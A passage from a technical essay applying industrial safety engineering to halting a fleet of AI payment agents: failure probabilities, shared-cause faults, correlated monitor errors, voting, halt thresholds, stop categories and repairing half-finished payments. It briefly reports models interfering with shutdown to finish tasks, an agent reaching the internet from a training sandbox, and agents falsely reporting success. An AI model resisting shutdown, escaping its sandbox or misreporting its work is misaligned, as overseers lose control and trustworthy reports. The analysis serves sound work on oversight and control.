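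PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β = 0.1 and yearly tests, the first term is 0.09²/3 = 0.0027 and the second is 0.1 × 0.1/2 = 0.005, for a total of 0.0077. The second path makes the halt between six and seven times less likely to fail, and about two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the tenth of failures that the paths share. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, leaves out the (1 − β) correction and gets a slightly more cautious 0.0083. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's fuller formula, which adds terms for repair time and for faults the system detects itself.

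Better testing raises the share of the PFD that comes from shared causes. With monthly tests, the PFD falls to about 0.0004, and 96% of that comes from shared causes. Independent faults rarely disable both paths at once, because a fault in one is usually found and repaired before the other breaks. But with the imperfect monthly drills described above, two paths still have a PFD of about 0.007, because faults that the drills miss can remain for up to three years, which gives both paths time to fail.

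Careless repairs can also remove the benefit of a second path. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a case in which hidden failures of a duplicated system contribute 0.000026 to the PFD. If the operators keep the process running but disconnect both halves for a month whenever one needs repair, they add 0.00146, more than 50 times as much. Disconnecting only the broken half adds 0.000037.

### What the two paths share

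The result now depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate even for valves. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Their review suggested values of 11% to 20% for the main types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. They concluded that earlier predictions for duplicated systems may have been too optimistic. Some installations had no shared failures in a given type of equipment, while others had far too many.

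No comparable review of agent fleets seems to exist, and their β could easily be higher than a valve's. With yearly tests, the two paths have a PFD of 0.012 at β = 0.2 and 0.026 at β = 0.5, which is only about twice as good as a single path. HSE warns that duplicate control processors that use the same technology and check each other are "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure". Two software gates in the same cloud account probably have much the same weakness.

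The company can at least look for what its two paths have in common.

| Shared part | How one fault disables both paths | A more separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Staff can't log in to close the gate, and can't revoke credentials either | Emergency accounts outside the service |
| Cloud account | The provider suspends the account, with the gate's controls and the revocation tool inside it, while agents elsewhere carry on | A limit that the bank enforces |
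| Network | Neither the stop command nor the revocation arrives | Permissions that expire without contact |
| Deployment pipeline, the system that installs new software | One bad update reaches the gate and the revocation tool together | Different release days and reviewers |
| Monitor built on the agents' own model | The monitor accepts the mistakes it should catch, so nobody uses either path | A fixed limit on payments per minute |

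Few pairs of agent halts would count as independent protection layers, because Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* requires showing that no common cause could disable both. A stop command and expiring permissions come closer than some other pairs, because a network failure that blocks the command also prevents the permissions from being renewed, so they expire.

A monitor that uses the same model as the agents needs particular attention. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random guessing. Across 349 models on a second set, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% expected from guessing. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture,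 agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake once both have made one, while β is the share of all failures that hit both paths, so the percentages can't be read as values of β. Exam questions may also be a poor guide to how a model checks invoices. But the results undermine the idea that buying the monitor's model from a second supplier makes the monitor independent.

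*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a team of investment agents, recommends drawing the agents from several models and mixing them with deterministic programs, whose behaviour doesn't depend on a language model. The payments company can easily add such a program, for example a rule that closes the gate when payments exceed, say, $300,000 a minute. The rule will miss subtle errors, but misleading text in an invoice can't stop it from closing the gate when payments pass that limit.

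Hardware can provide some separation too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA Sentry, a design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. Faults in that computer shouldn't disable the monitor. NVIDIA says Sentry needs only milliseconds to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary. But if a misplaced decimal point led an agent to overpay a supplier through the approved system, Sentry might do nothing, because the agent wouldn't have left its boundary.

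### The person in the chain

The calculations so far are for a halt that starts automatically. In many companies, a person has to see an alarm, decide that it is real and give the order. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which plants commonly use to decide how reliable a shutdown system must be, that response is typically assigned a PFD of about 0.1. HSE also gives about 0.1 as the typical figure for a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best that a site could achieve with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

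If the payments company requires a person's order, the halt fails when either the person or the equipment fails. With two paths and yearly tests, the chance of failure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9923), or about 0.107. The person accounts for over 90% of that chance. Monthly tests make the equipment almost 18 times more reliable but lower the total only from 0.107 to 0.100. If the company faces one emergency a year, it should expect one failed halt a decade, more or less regardless of what it spends on the gate.

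The same person reduces risk much more as an extra layer than as a required step. In E2G's worked example, analysts expect someone to forget to stop a transfer into a new tank of flammable solvent once in ten years. An alarm with an operator's response, at a PFD of 0.1, reduces this to one unchecked overfill in 100 years. The company will tolerate one in 10,000 years, so a separate automatic shutdown has to provide the remaining factor of 100. The operator's 0.1 multiplies the other figures here because the automatic system acts whether or not the operator does, whereas in the payments company's manual halt, where the operator is a required step, the 0.1 is added.

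The company could therefore let the monitor close the gate and also let a person close it sooner. The person then backs up the monitor and the rule, but not the gate, which the person and the monitor both need. Requiring extra approvals makes a halt more likely to fail. If two managers must both agree, and each fails to respond one time in ten, the order is not given 19% of the time. If either manager can give the order, this falls to 1%. Both figures assume that the managers' failures are independent, which is doubtful if the same paging service calls both of them.

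Assuming that the company's managers would fail only as often as the plant operator, with a probability of 0.1, is also generous. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says that if a site relies on an alarm to prevent a major accident, the alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one, even when the claimed probability of failure is 0.1 or higher. A site that claims a probability below 0.1 has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system and meet all the requirements for one in the process-industry standard. HSE's other guidance expects each such alarm to have a clear written procedure, with a response that is simple, obvious and always the same. Deciding whether to stop every payment the company makes does not fit that description. A manager who is called at three in the morning and has no written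 threshold might well fail more than one time in ten.

### Halt completeness

A valve usually either closes or fails to close, but a fleet can also partly stop, so the company has to decide what counts as a successful halt before it can calculate the chance of one.

Suppose the company sends a separate stop message to each of its 5,000 agents, and each agent independently has a 0.001 chance of failing to stop. On average, five agents keep running. The chance that all of them stop is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. For a 50% chance of a complete halt, each agent could fail no more than about once in 7,200 attempts, and for a 99% chance, no more than roughly once in 500,000.

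Whether this matters depends on what the agents that keep running can do. Five payment agents together move about $12,000 an hour, which the company can recover or write off. If the company counts a halt as successful when no more than ten agents keep running (99.8% completeness), the halt succeeds nearly 99% of the time. But even one remaining agent could undo the halt if it has permission to restart the others.

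Agents that start sub-agents increase the number of processes to stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the observation that stopping an agent may require intervention on each of its sub-agents. If every payment agent had four sub-agents, the company would have to stop 25,000 processes, and about 25 would survive. Revocation can avoid this if each sub-agent's credential derives from its parent's, because cancelling the parent's credential invalidates all of them. A halt also has to stop more than one kind of program. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a deployed system includes a program that runs the model, others that link the model to its tools, and the services that those tools use.

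A central gate avoids stragglers but is a single point of failure. If it also has a 0.001 chance of failing, the average number of agents still running is again five (0.001 × 5,000). But separate messages nearly always leave a few stragglers, whereas the gate usually leaves none and, once in a thousand emergencies, leaves all 5,000 running. An hour of the full fleet costs up to $12 million, which might ruin a company that could easily absorb the cost of five stragglers.

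Using both methods works much better than using either alone. If the gate fails, the stop messages still reduce the fleet to about five agents. The remaining danger is that a single cause, such as a lost network or an administrator who can't log in, could defeat both at once, so the beta factor matters here too.

### Where the calculation breaks down

With two paths, automatic triggering, monthly tests and one emergency a year, the formula predicts one failed halt in about 2,300 years, which is not credible. King (2015), in *LOPA*, warns that layer-of-protection analysis is so simple that it can create a false sense that "all is well". The error usually comes from the assumptions, and the chip maker Microchip lists three common ones: failures occur at a constant rate, proof tests are perfect, and duplicate channels fail independently.

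A constant rate makes some sense for a valve that corrodes slowly, but a software gate tends to break when someone changes it or something around it. If the company makes 50 changes a year and each has a 1 in 500 chance of silently disabling the halt, λ is again 0.1. But the faults now occur on release days, so the company should test the halt after every release, before the new version handles payments, instead of waiting for the monthly drill. Many industrial accidents also have causes other than wear. Durán's *Process Safety and Functional Safety in Support of Asset Productivity and Integrity* cites research that traced about 58% of them to poor specification or inadequate design, and 21% to changes made after the process was running.

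The company will also struggle to estimate its λ. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a component that would go about 56 years before its first failed yearly test. An installation with 25 of them would have a failure about every second year, which is enough to learn from. The payments company has only one gate. If its true rate were 0.5 a year, five times the illustrative figure, there would still be a 22% chance of no faults in three years, so three years of clean drills can't rule out a PFD five times too high.

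Design faults are worse because the formula leaves them out. A gate that can't handle more than 1,000 refusals a second will fail in every emergency that demands more, even if someone recently tested it with 50 agents. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the gate has a fault of this kind that no drill would reveal. The true PFD is then at least 0.02, and testing more often can't bring it below that. A second gate running the same code doesn't help either, since β is 1 for that fault.

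Redmill explains that because all software faults are systematic, engineers can't deduce a program's reliability from random failure rates, nor can they establish high reliability by testing in any practical length of time. The IEC likewise explains, in a text that the electronics company Omron reprints in *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, that a numerical demonstration is generally possible only for random hardware failures. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, adds that IEC 61508 deliberately leaves out the probability of systematic failure, and that the subject is controversial.

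The emergency itself may also break the halt. Engineers calculate the expected number of failed halts by multiplying the PFD by the number of demands. This is valid only if a demand doesn't make failure more likely, but in a fleet it often might. A faulty update to the identity service could give agents permissions they shouldn't have and also stop staff from revoking them. A runaway fleet could flood the network that carries the stop command. An attacker would try to disable the gate first. If one emergency in 20 has a cause that also defeats the halt, the chance of failure rises from 0.0077 to 0.057.

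HSE says that a plant's shutdown system must survive the hazardous event and other outside influences, such as lightning and rodents. *The Law of Stop* similarly requires a stop for agents to rest on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or circumvent. This protection must be part of the design, and no amount of testing under calm conditions can replace it.

### What the standards require besides a number

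IEC 61508 allows for these gaps. It asks for a calculated PFD where the failures are random, and adds requirements that don't depend on the calculation. It sets a minimum tolerance for hardware faults, so that a favourable failure rate can't by itself justify relying on a single component. For software, the target level determines how rigorous the development has to be. Redmill describes the baseline at SIL 1 as sound engineering practice, with repeatable and documented processes, thorough checking, a record of decisions and results, and independent assessment. Higher levels add further requirements. Ladkin explains that the standard grades a component's "systematic capability", which indicates how suitable the component is for a function at a given level but has no probability attached.

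The standards rely on diversity to protect against shared design faults. HSE recommends using different technology, construction, manufacturers or software, depending on the required level. It notes that diversity doesn't help with random hardware faults, for which ordinary duplication works, and it prefers simple technical solutions to complex ones. The payments company may need both a second copy of the gate, to protect against a server failure, and a spending limit that the bank enforces with its own software, to protect against a mistake in the gate's code.

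Redmill objects that none of this proves anything about the failure rate. A careful process doesn't necessarily produce a system that meets its target, and even if it did, nobody could demonstrate it. The standard's levels of effort reflect a judgement about what would support a reasonable claim. British practice deals with the uncertainty partly by limiting the reliability that people can claim for a system. HSE assumes that a process control system not designated as safety-related fails on at least one in ten demands. By that convention, a company that built its halt like any other business software could claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1, whatever the value of λτ/2.

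Machine learning weakens the case for process requirements further. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that rigorous development techniques are not enough for a learned model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still uses integrity levels as one starting point for measuring agents, because they tie the rigour of development and the target failure probability to the consequences of a failure.

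The simplest way around this difficulty is to keep learned models out of the parts that have to work. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2024) on functional safety and AI covers this arrangement, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that an AI system controls. A more detailed specification is being developed, and the comment period on the committee draft of its third part, which gives examples of application, closed in April 2026. In the payments company, a model could still flag suspicious invoices early. The spending limit, the gate and the expiry check would be short programs with fixed rules. A reviewer can read such programs in full, and they change far less often than the agents do.

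## Calculating when a false halt is worth its cost

Adding a second way to stop the fleet makes it more likely that the fleet will be stopped by mistake. Two valves in a pipe make a missed shutdown less likely because either can cut the flow, but either can also cut it when nothing is wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand conclude in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that such backups make a system safer but more prone to spurious trips.

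### What a spurious trip costs a plant

IEC 61508 classes a spurious trip as a safe failure because the plant ends up in its safe state, but OREDA, the offshore industry's reliability database, classes it as a critical failure because it interrupts production.

Spurious trips can also make a plant less safe. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that operators lose trust in a system that keeps tripping and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. People also have to investigate each trip and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand add that shutdowns and start-ups put stress on equipment. A trip can also be dangerous in itself, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving.

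The payments company can estimate how much bypassing would add to its halt's PFD. If the gate closes falsely ten times a year, and staff leave it bypassed for two days each time while they look for the cause, the gate is out of service for 20 days a year. That adds 20/365 = 0.055, more than the 0.05 that hidden faults contribute when the gate is tested yearly.

IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. According to Ye, engineers often ignore this requirement because a function's SIL depends only on missed demands and neither standard gives a formula for spurious trips. Hayes (2021), in *How to Mitigate Process Control Safety Risks*, advises plants to examine every trip in detail and fix the cause, such as badly configured equipment or a faulty procedure.

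### Voting

Plants can reduce spurious trips through sensor voting. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two sensors can trip the shutdown. Two-out-of-two requires both, and two-out-of-three requires any two of three.

The table compares them, using Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas for missed demands and Ye's for spurious trips. As before, λ is the number of dangerous undetected failures a year and τ is the time between tests. The number of false alarms one sensor gives a year is s, and the time it takes to repair the sensor, in years, is r. The examples assume λ = 0.1, yearly tests, s = 0.5 and repairs within a day.

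| Arrangement | Chance of missing a demand | Example | Spurious trips a year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λτ/2 | 0.05 | s | 0.5 |
| One out of two | (λτ)²/3 | 0.003 | 2s | 1 |
| Two out of two | λτ | 0.1 | 2s²r | 0.001 |
| Two out of three | (λτ)² | 0.01 | 6s²r | 0.004 |

Two-out-of-two misses twice as many demands as a single sensor, because a fault in either sensor blocks the trip. But it trips spuriously only if the second sensor also gives a false signal before the first is repaired. If each sensor gives s false signals a year, the first false signal comes at a rate of 2s a year. The chance that the other sensor also gives one during a repair lasting r years is about sr, so the spurious trip rate is about 2s²r. With three sensors, any two of which can cause a trip, the first false signal comes at a rate of 3s and either of the other two sensors can give the second,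 so the rate is about 3s × 2sr = 6s²r.

Failures with a shared cause add βλτ/2 to the fraction of demands missed by the one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three arrangements, and βs to the spurious trip rate of the two arrangements that need two votes. With β = 0.1 for both kinds of failure, two-out-of-three misses about one demand in 76 and trips spuriously about once in 19 years. One-out-of-two misses one demand in 130 but trips spuriously every year. In practice, β may differ between the two kinds of failure because, as Lundteigen and Rausand note, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close early.

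Two-out-of-three voting is common because it does fairly well at avoiding both missed trips and spurious ones. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* lists gas turbines, compressors and heaters among its usual uses. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021) says many plants switched to it to reduce spurious trips. Some then combined the voting with a control scheme that also uses three sensors, without really analysing the effect. If both functions read the same sensors, the shutdown layer is no longer separate from normal control.

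The choice also depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false halt costs the payments company $0.5 million in penalties, delayed refunds and staff time, and failing to halt in a real emergency costs $20 million, which is what the fleet pays out in 100 minutes. If the company faces one emergency a year and its monitors fail as often as the sensors above, the two errors together cost an average of $0.65 million a year with one-out-of-two, $2 million with two-out-of-two and $0.29 million with two-out-of-three. One-out-of-two is cheaper than two-out-of-three only if a missed emergency costs more than about 175 times as much as a false halt.

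Voting can't remove false alarms with causes outside the sensors. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of sunlight that a detector registers as fire and a real flame from welding. Every flame detector facing the welder may respond, in which case voting won't prevent the false alarm. Similarly, three monitors that watch payment volumes may all report a runaway fleet when the company clears a backlog of invoices at the end of the month.

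### The halting threshold

The company also has to decide how likely an emergency must be before it halts. Let p be that probability, C the cost of a false halt and L the cost of failing to halt in a real emergency. Halting risks an unnecessary stop, at an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Halting is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + L)

With C = $0.5 million and L = $20 million, the threshold is 0.5/20.5, or 2.4%. The company should halt even when it is about 97% sure that nothing is wrong.

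This calculation leaves out the cost of halting in a real emergency. If the company also pays C in that case, the condition becomes pL > C and the threshold rises slightly, to 2.5%.

Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* derives a treatment threshold of 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting L for B and C for H gives the formula above.

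*Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that an alarm threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust the threshold as the stakes change. In a week when the fleet's average payment rises from $400 to $2,000, L might rise to $100 million. If C stays the same, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

### A hundred alarms, two of them real

If the company's monitor raises 100 alarms a year and two are real, an alarm alone indicates a 2% chance of an emergency, just below the 2.4% threshold. Halting at every alarm would cost 98 × $0.5 million = $49 million a year in false halts, compared with 2 × $20 million = $40 million for ignoring them all.

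A second check improves greatly on both figures. Suppose someone compares the fleet's payments with the bank's records, and this check confirms 90% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms. On average it confirms 1.8 real emergencies and 9.8 false alarms, so a confirmed alarm has a 1.8/11.6 = 16% chance of being real, well above the threshold. An alarm that the check doesn't confirm has a 0.2% chance, well below it. If the company halts only on confirmed alarms, it loses $4.9 million to false halts and $4 million to missed emergencies. If the check takes five minutes, it adds another $1.8 million, because the fleet can lose $1 million during each of the 1.8 emergencies it confirms. The total is $10.7 million.

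The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probability thresholds for a similar decision in medicine. A doctor should order a test above the lower threshold and treat at once above the higher one. For the payments company and its five-minute check, the thresholds are about 0.3% and 13%. The company should ignore an alarm if the probability that it is real is below 0.3%, check it if the probability is between 0.3% and 13%, and halt immediately if it is higher.

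Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar arrangement for single actions. Its auto mode evaluates each proposed action before it runs, lets safe ones through and sends ambiguous ones for additional checks (InfoQ, 2026). The blogger Simon Willison pointed out that, by Anthropic's figures, auto mode would still not have prevented the action in 11% of cases, close to the 10% assumed here. Checking also adds running costs, and OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

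Developers of monitors often start with a limit on false alarms instead of with costs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tunes monitors that read a model's internal activity to catch as many bad actions as possible within such a limit. It also gives a formula that weighs benefits against costs, but its experiments don't measure what a false block costs. A limit chosen this way can lose money. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that stop a robot and reset it when a task seems to be failing. In one setting, a monitor interrupted 9.68% of the runs that would have succeeded. A monitor that caught every failure on time could have broken even at about that rate, but this one missed some failures and caught others late, so it raised the cost per completed task.

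### Halting in stages

A company that can stop just part of its fleet can act on weaker evidence, because a false halt interrupts less work. OpenAI is building tools to halt its internal evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

The payments company might have three stages of halt. It could withdraw one permission, such as the right to pay bank accounts added in the past month. It could stop one type of task, such as all invoice payments. Or it could stop the whole fleet. The costs and savings in this table are illustrative.

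| Halt | Cost if false | Loss prevented if real | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the next narrower halt above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to new accounts | $25,000 | $8 million | 0.3% | – |
| All invoice payments | $200,000 | $14 million | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Whole fleet | $500,000 | $20 million | 2.4% | 4.8% |

An unchecked alarm, with its 2% chance of being real, now justifies withdrawing the permission at once. Stopping all invoice payments would also be better than doing nothing, but it costs $175,000 more than the first stage and prevents another $6 million in losses, so it is worth the extra cost only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.175/6.175 = 2.8%. By the same reasoning, the threshold for stopping the whole fleet doubles from 2.4% to 4.8% once the company can stop invoice payments alone. A confirmed alarm has a 16% chance of being real, which is still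 well above that threshold.

A narrow halt can also limit losses while staff carry out the second check. Withdrawing the permission on all 100 alarms costs about $2.5 million a year in false halts. If it cuts losses during the check by 40%, it saves only $0.7 million when the check takes five minutes but $4.3 million when it takes 30. The company should probably make its check faster before it adds this stage to every alarm.

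Restarting a single agent is narrower still, and even that doesn't always pay. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gives a formula for the change in the success rate when an alarm triggers a clean restart. Let a be the chance that the agent would succeed if left alone, b the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed in the time left, d the share of failing attempts that the monitor catches, and f the share of good attempts that it interrupts. The gain is

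(1 − a)db − af(1 − b)

If a = 0.8, b = 0.5, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, restarts rescue nine of every 100 tasks and ruin four. If the agents improve until a = 0.95, restarts triggered by the same monitor rescue about two and ruin almost five. Better agents therefore need a monitor with fewer false alarms. When a fresh attempt cannot succeed, restarting rescues nothing even with perfect detection, though stopping early may still save money.

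### Where the threshold is unreliable

Few companies know L to within a factor of ten. If L could be anywhere from $5 million to $100 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 9% down to 0.5%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a scale that grades agents' harmful actions from 0 to 10. A reversible change to a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a live database is a 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company is a 10. Such a scale can be used to rank emergencies, but someone still has to estimate the dollar loss for each grade.

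Working backwards from the threshold may be easier. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk implicitly judges an untreated disease to be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. For the payments company, halting at a 2% risk makes sense if a missed emergency is at least 49 times as bad as a false halt. Managers who can't agree on L may still agree on whether it is at least 49 times C.

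The probability that an alarm is real is also uncertain. Two real emergencies in 100 alarms are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, which covers every threshold in the staged example. *Removable Defects* observes that a well-run system produces few catastrophes to learn from, so the data must come from history, simulation or other agents' failures.

C and L also fall on different people. If a false halt costs the company's suppliers another $1 million in late payments, counting their losses raises the threshold from 2.4% to 7%, so a company that looks only at its own accounts would halt too readily. If customers or the public bore most of the damage from an emergency, it would halt too late. In one scenario in *The Law of Stop*, halting an agent leaves desalination plants down for days, and the people who depend on them have no other water. That halt does serious harm even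 when the emergency is real, so L has to be the extra harm from carrying on instead of halting, which could be small or even negative.

L also changes during an incident. A 30-minute check would let the payments fleet lose up to $6 million before a halt, which lowers the threshold for halting without a check from 13% to under 6%. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause suspect activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a longer delay, in which the agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox. In 2.5 hours the payments fleet would pay out $30 million, 1.5 times the L used in these calculations.

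In a fleet of copies, the first stage of a staged halt may also miss the harmful payments. The company expects to save $8 million by blocking payments to new accounts, but that estimate is valid only if the fault sends money there. If the fault were a misplaced decimal point, the agents would overpay suppliers whose accounts have been on file for years, and the first stage would prevent none of it. Staff who see a halt in force may also assume that they have contained the problem. The company could guard against this with a timer that widens the halt to the whole fleet after five minutes, unless the bank's records show that the wrong payments have stopped.

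## Work left half done, and the risks of restarting

Suppose a payment agent matches a $400 invoice to a purchase order, tells the bank to pay the supplier, waits for confirmation and records the payment in the company's ledger. If a halt arrives after the bank has paid but before the agent records the payment, the ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid, so another agent may pay it again. The task is in a partial state, meaning that only some of its steps have taken effect.

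If 12% of the company's 5,000 agents are in the middle of a task when they are stopped, the halt leaves 600 tasks unfinished. If 5% of those tasks include a step outside the company, such as a payment, that the company can't reverse and hasn't recorded, a person will need to repair 30 tasks. At 20 minutes each, the repairs take ten hours. If staff first have to find those 30 by checking all 600 tasks at five minutes each, the search adds 50 hours.

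The number of repairs depends on the length of the gap between paying and recording. Each agent completes a task every ten minutes, so these percentages imply that a task takes 72 seconds and the gap lasts 3.6 seconds. If the company cut the gap to one second, a halt would leave about eight tasks to repair instead of 30.

Payments still on their way to the bank need settling too. Kelly counts this as a separate part of a halt in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, a post for a company that sells agent controls.

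### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for robot arms. Each category has an equivalent for agents.

| Category | Machine | Fleet | When to use it in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Close the gate and revoke credentials at once | Wrong payments are going out, or agents ignore orders |
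| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Give out no new tasks, let agents finish and record the current step, then revoke credentials | The danger allows a short delay and the agents still behave predictably |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause the agents and leave their credentials valid | Planned pauses, such as a change of settings |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping a machine when there is danger, but category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. The same restriction makes sense for pausing agents, since a paused agent with valid credentials can resume making payments as soon as anything restarts it.

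A category 0 stop leaves the most half-finished work. A category 1 stop leaves less, but it relies on the cooperation of an agent that may be the source of the problem. For example, an agent that has misread a decimal point will finish its step by paying the wrong amount. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks that users interrupted with new instructions, and found that even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. Kelly also summarises tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. Even an orderly stop can do harm if the system has misjudged the situation, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

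Suppliers describe category 1 slightly differently, and the difference matters for agents. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* describes turning the power off only when the controlled shutdown is complete, whereas wenglor describes disconnecting it after a time delay. If the company waits for every agent to report that it has finished, a stuck agent can keep its credentials indefinitely. A timer that the agents can't change would end the grace period whether or not they had finished.

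The company could also combine the two categories by closing the payment gate immediately but letting agents write to the ledger for another 30 seconds. No new money would leave, and most agents that had made a payment but not yet recorded it could finish. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order in NVIDIA software that runs models for agents. When a user changes an instruction, the software first revokes the old run's authority to publish output, then limits its remaining work and certifies what the new run can inherit. A faulty agent could still write false ledger entries during the 30 seconds, so the company should check those entries against the bank's records.

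### Preventing a second payment

An idempotency key is a reference attached to a request so that the recipient carries it out only once. If an agent sends a payment request with the key "invoice 8841, payment 1" and another agent later sends a request with the same key, the bank returns the original result and doesn't transfer the money again.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents manage without such keys. In 25,930 simulated runs, nine models charged customers, sent emails and made other changes through services that sometimes failed to reply. When the change had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six leading models nearly always checked before trying again, and duplicated the change in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit, they checked, found nothing, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Offering a key on every change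 cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Software that retried automatically without checking lowered the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

Li also proves that checking can't replace keys unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose a payment order times out. It may be lost, or it may reach the bank in an hour, and until then the bank's records look the same in both cases. An agent that eventually pays again when the order is lost will also pay again when it is late, and the supplier then gets both payments. When delays varied widely and agents waited up to an hour before checking, the payment, email or other change happened exactly once in 84% of runs. With keys and a program to attach them, it happened exactly once in 94% of runs and took far less time.

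A key gives no protection if the retry carries a new one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, crashed an agent just after it made a transfer, then restored it to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. The agent wrote a new reference for the same transfer, and the simulated bank paid twice in all ten trials. Ten runs without a checkpoint produced no duplicates.

A program outside the agent should therefore generate the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating it from the agent's identity, the type and content of the action, and a time period. This method could fail after a fleet-wide halt, because a replacement agent or a restart the next day would produce a different key for the same invoice. The invoice number and instalment would be safer inputs. A key works only while the bank keeps a record of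 it, and it cannot correct a payment that was wrong the first time.

### Logs and compensating actions

A program that keeps a write-ahead log records each step in durable storage before taking it, then records the result. If the gate writes "about to pay invoice 8841" before it forwards the order, an entry without a result identifies a payment that someone needs to check. The log could narrow the search from 600 open tasks to the few dozen with an unresolved payment. Only the bank's records can show whether the money left, and the log can't bring it back. The gate should keep this log because agents' own reports are unreliable. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate.

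Compensating actions go further and try to repair the damage. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting each long database transaction, which would hold up shorter ones, into a series of short transactions called a saga. The database then either completes the whole series or runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

According to arc42's *Saga Pattern*, some steps in a modern saga can be compensated, but the saga must run forward once a step called the pivot takes effect. The steps after the pivot are designed to be repeated until they succeed. For an invoice, the agent might first reserve money in a department's budget, a reservation the company can later release. The payment is the pivot, and the ledger entry comes after it. The company should release the reservation if a halt arrives before the payment, and complete the ledger entry if it arrives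 afterwards.

Completing the task is enough only if the payment was correct. If a misplaced decimal point turned $400 into $4,000, the ledger entry would accurately record the payment, but the company would still have to ask the supplier for $3,600 back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, explains that payments and messages often can't literally be undone because they are outside the agent's control. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

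The consequences of a step can also remain after it is reversed. By the time a payment is reversed, for example, the supplier may have shipped the goods. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that other agents may already have used a failed agent's data, which could invalidate their actions too, and that undoing steps in the wrong order can cause further side effects.

It is usually better to delay irreversible steps. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back such steps until it has checked the whole task. If a halt comes before the check, the agent has sent nothing that the company needs to recover. In Cordon's tests, tasks also took about a quarter less time than with ordinary execution, excluding waits for approval. But the system can release a wrong payment if the check misses the error.

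### Snapshots, and what they can't restore

To find out where everything stood at the halt, the company has to combine records from thousands of agents, the ledger and the bank. These records come from slightly different moments. If the company reads its account balance before a $400 payment leaves and the list of payments in transit afterwards, it counts the $400 twice. If it reads the list first and the balance after the payment leaves, it may not count the $400 at all.

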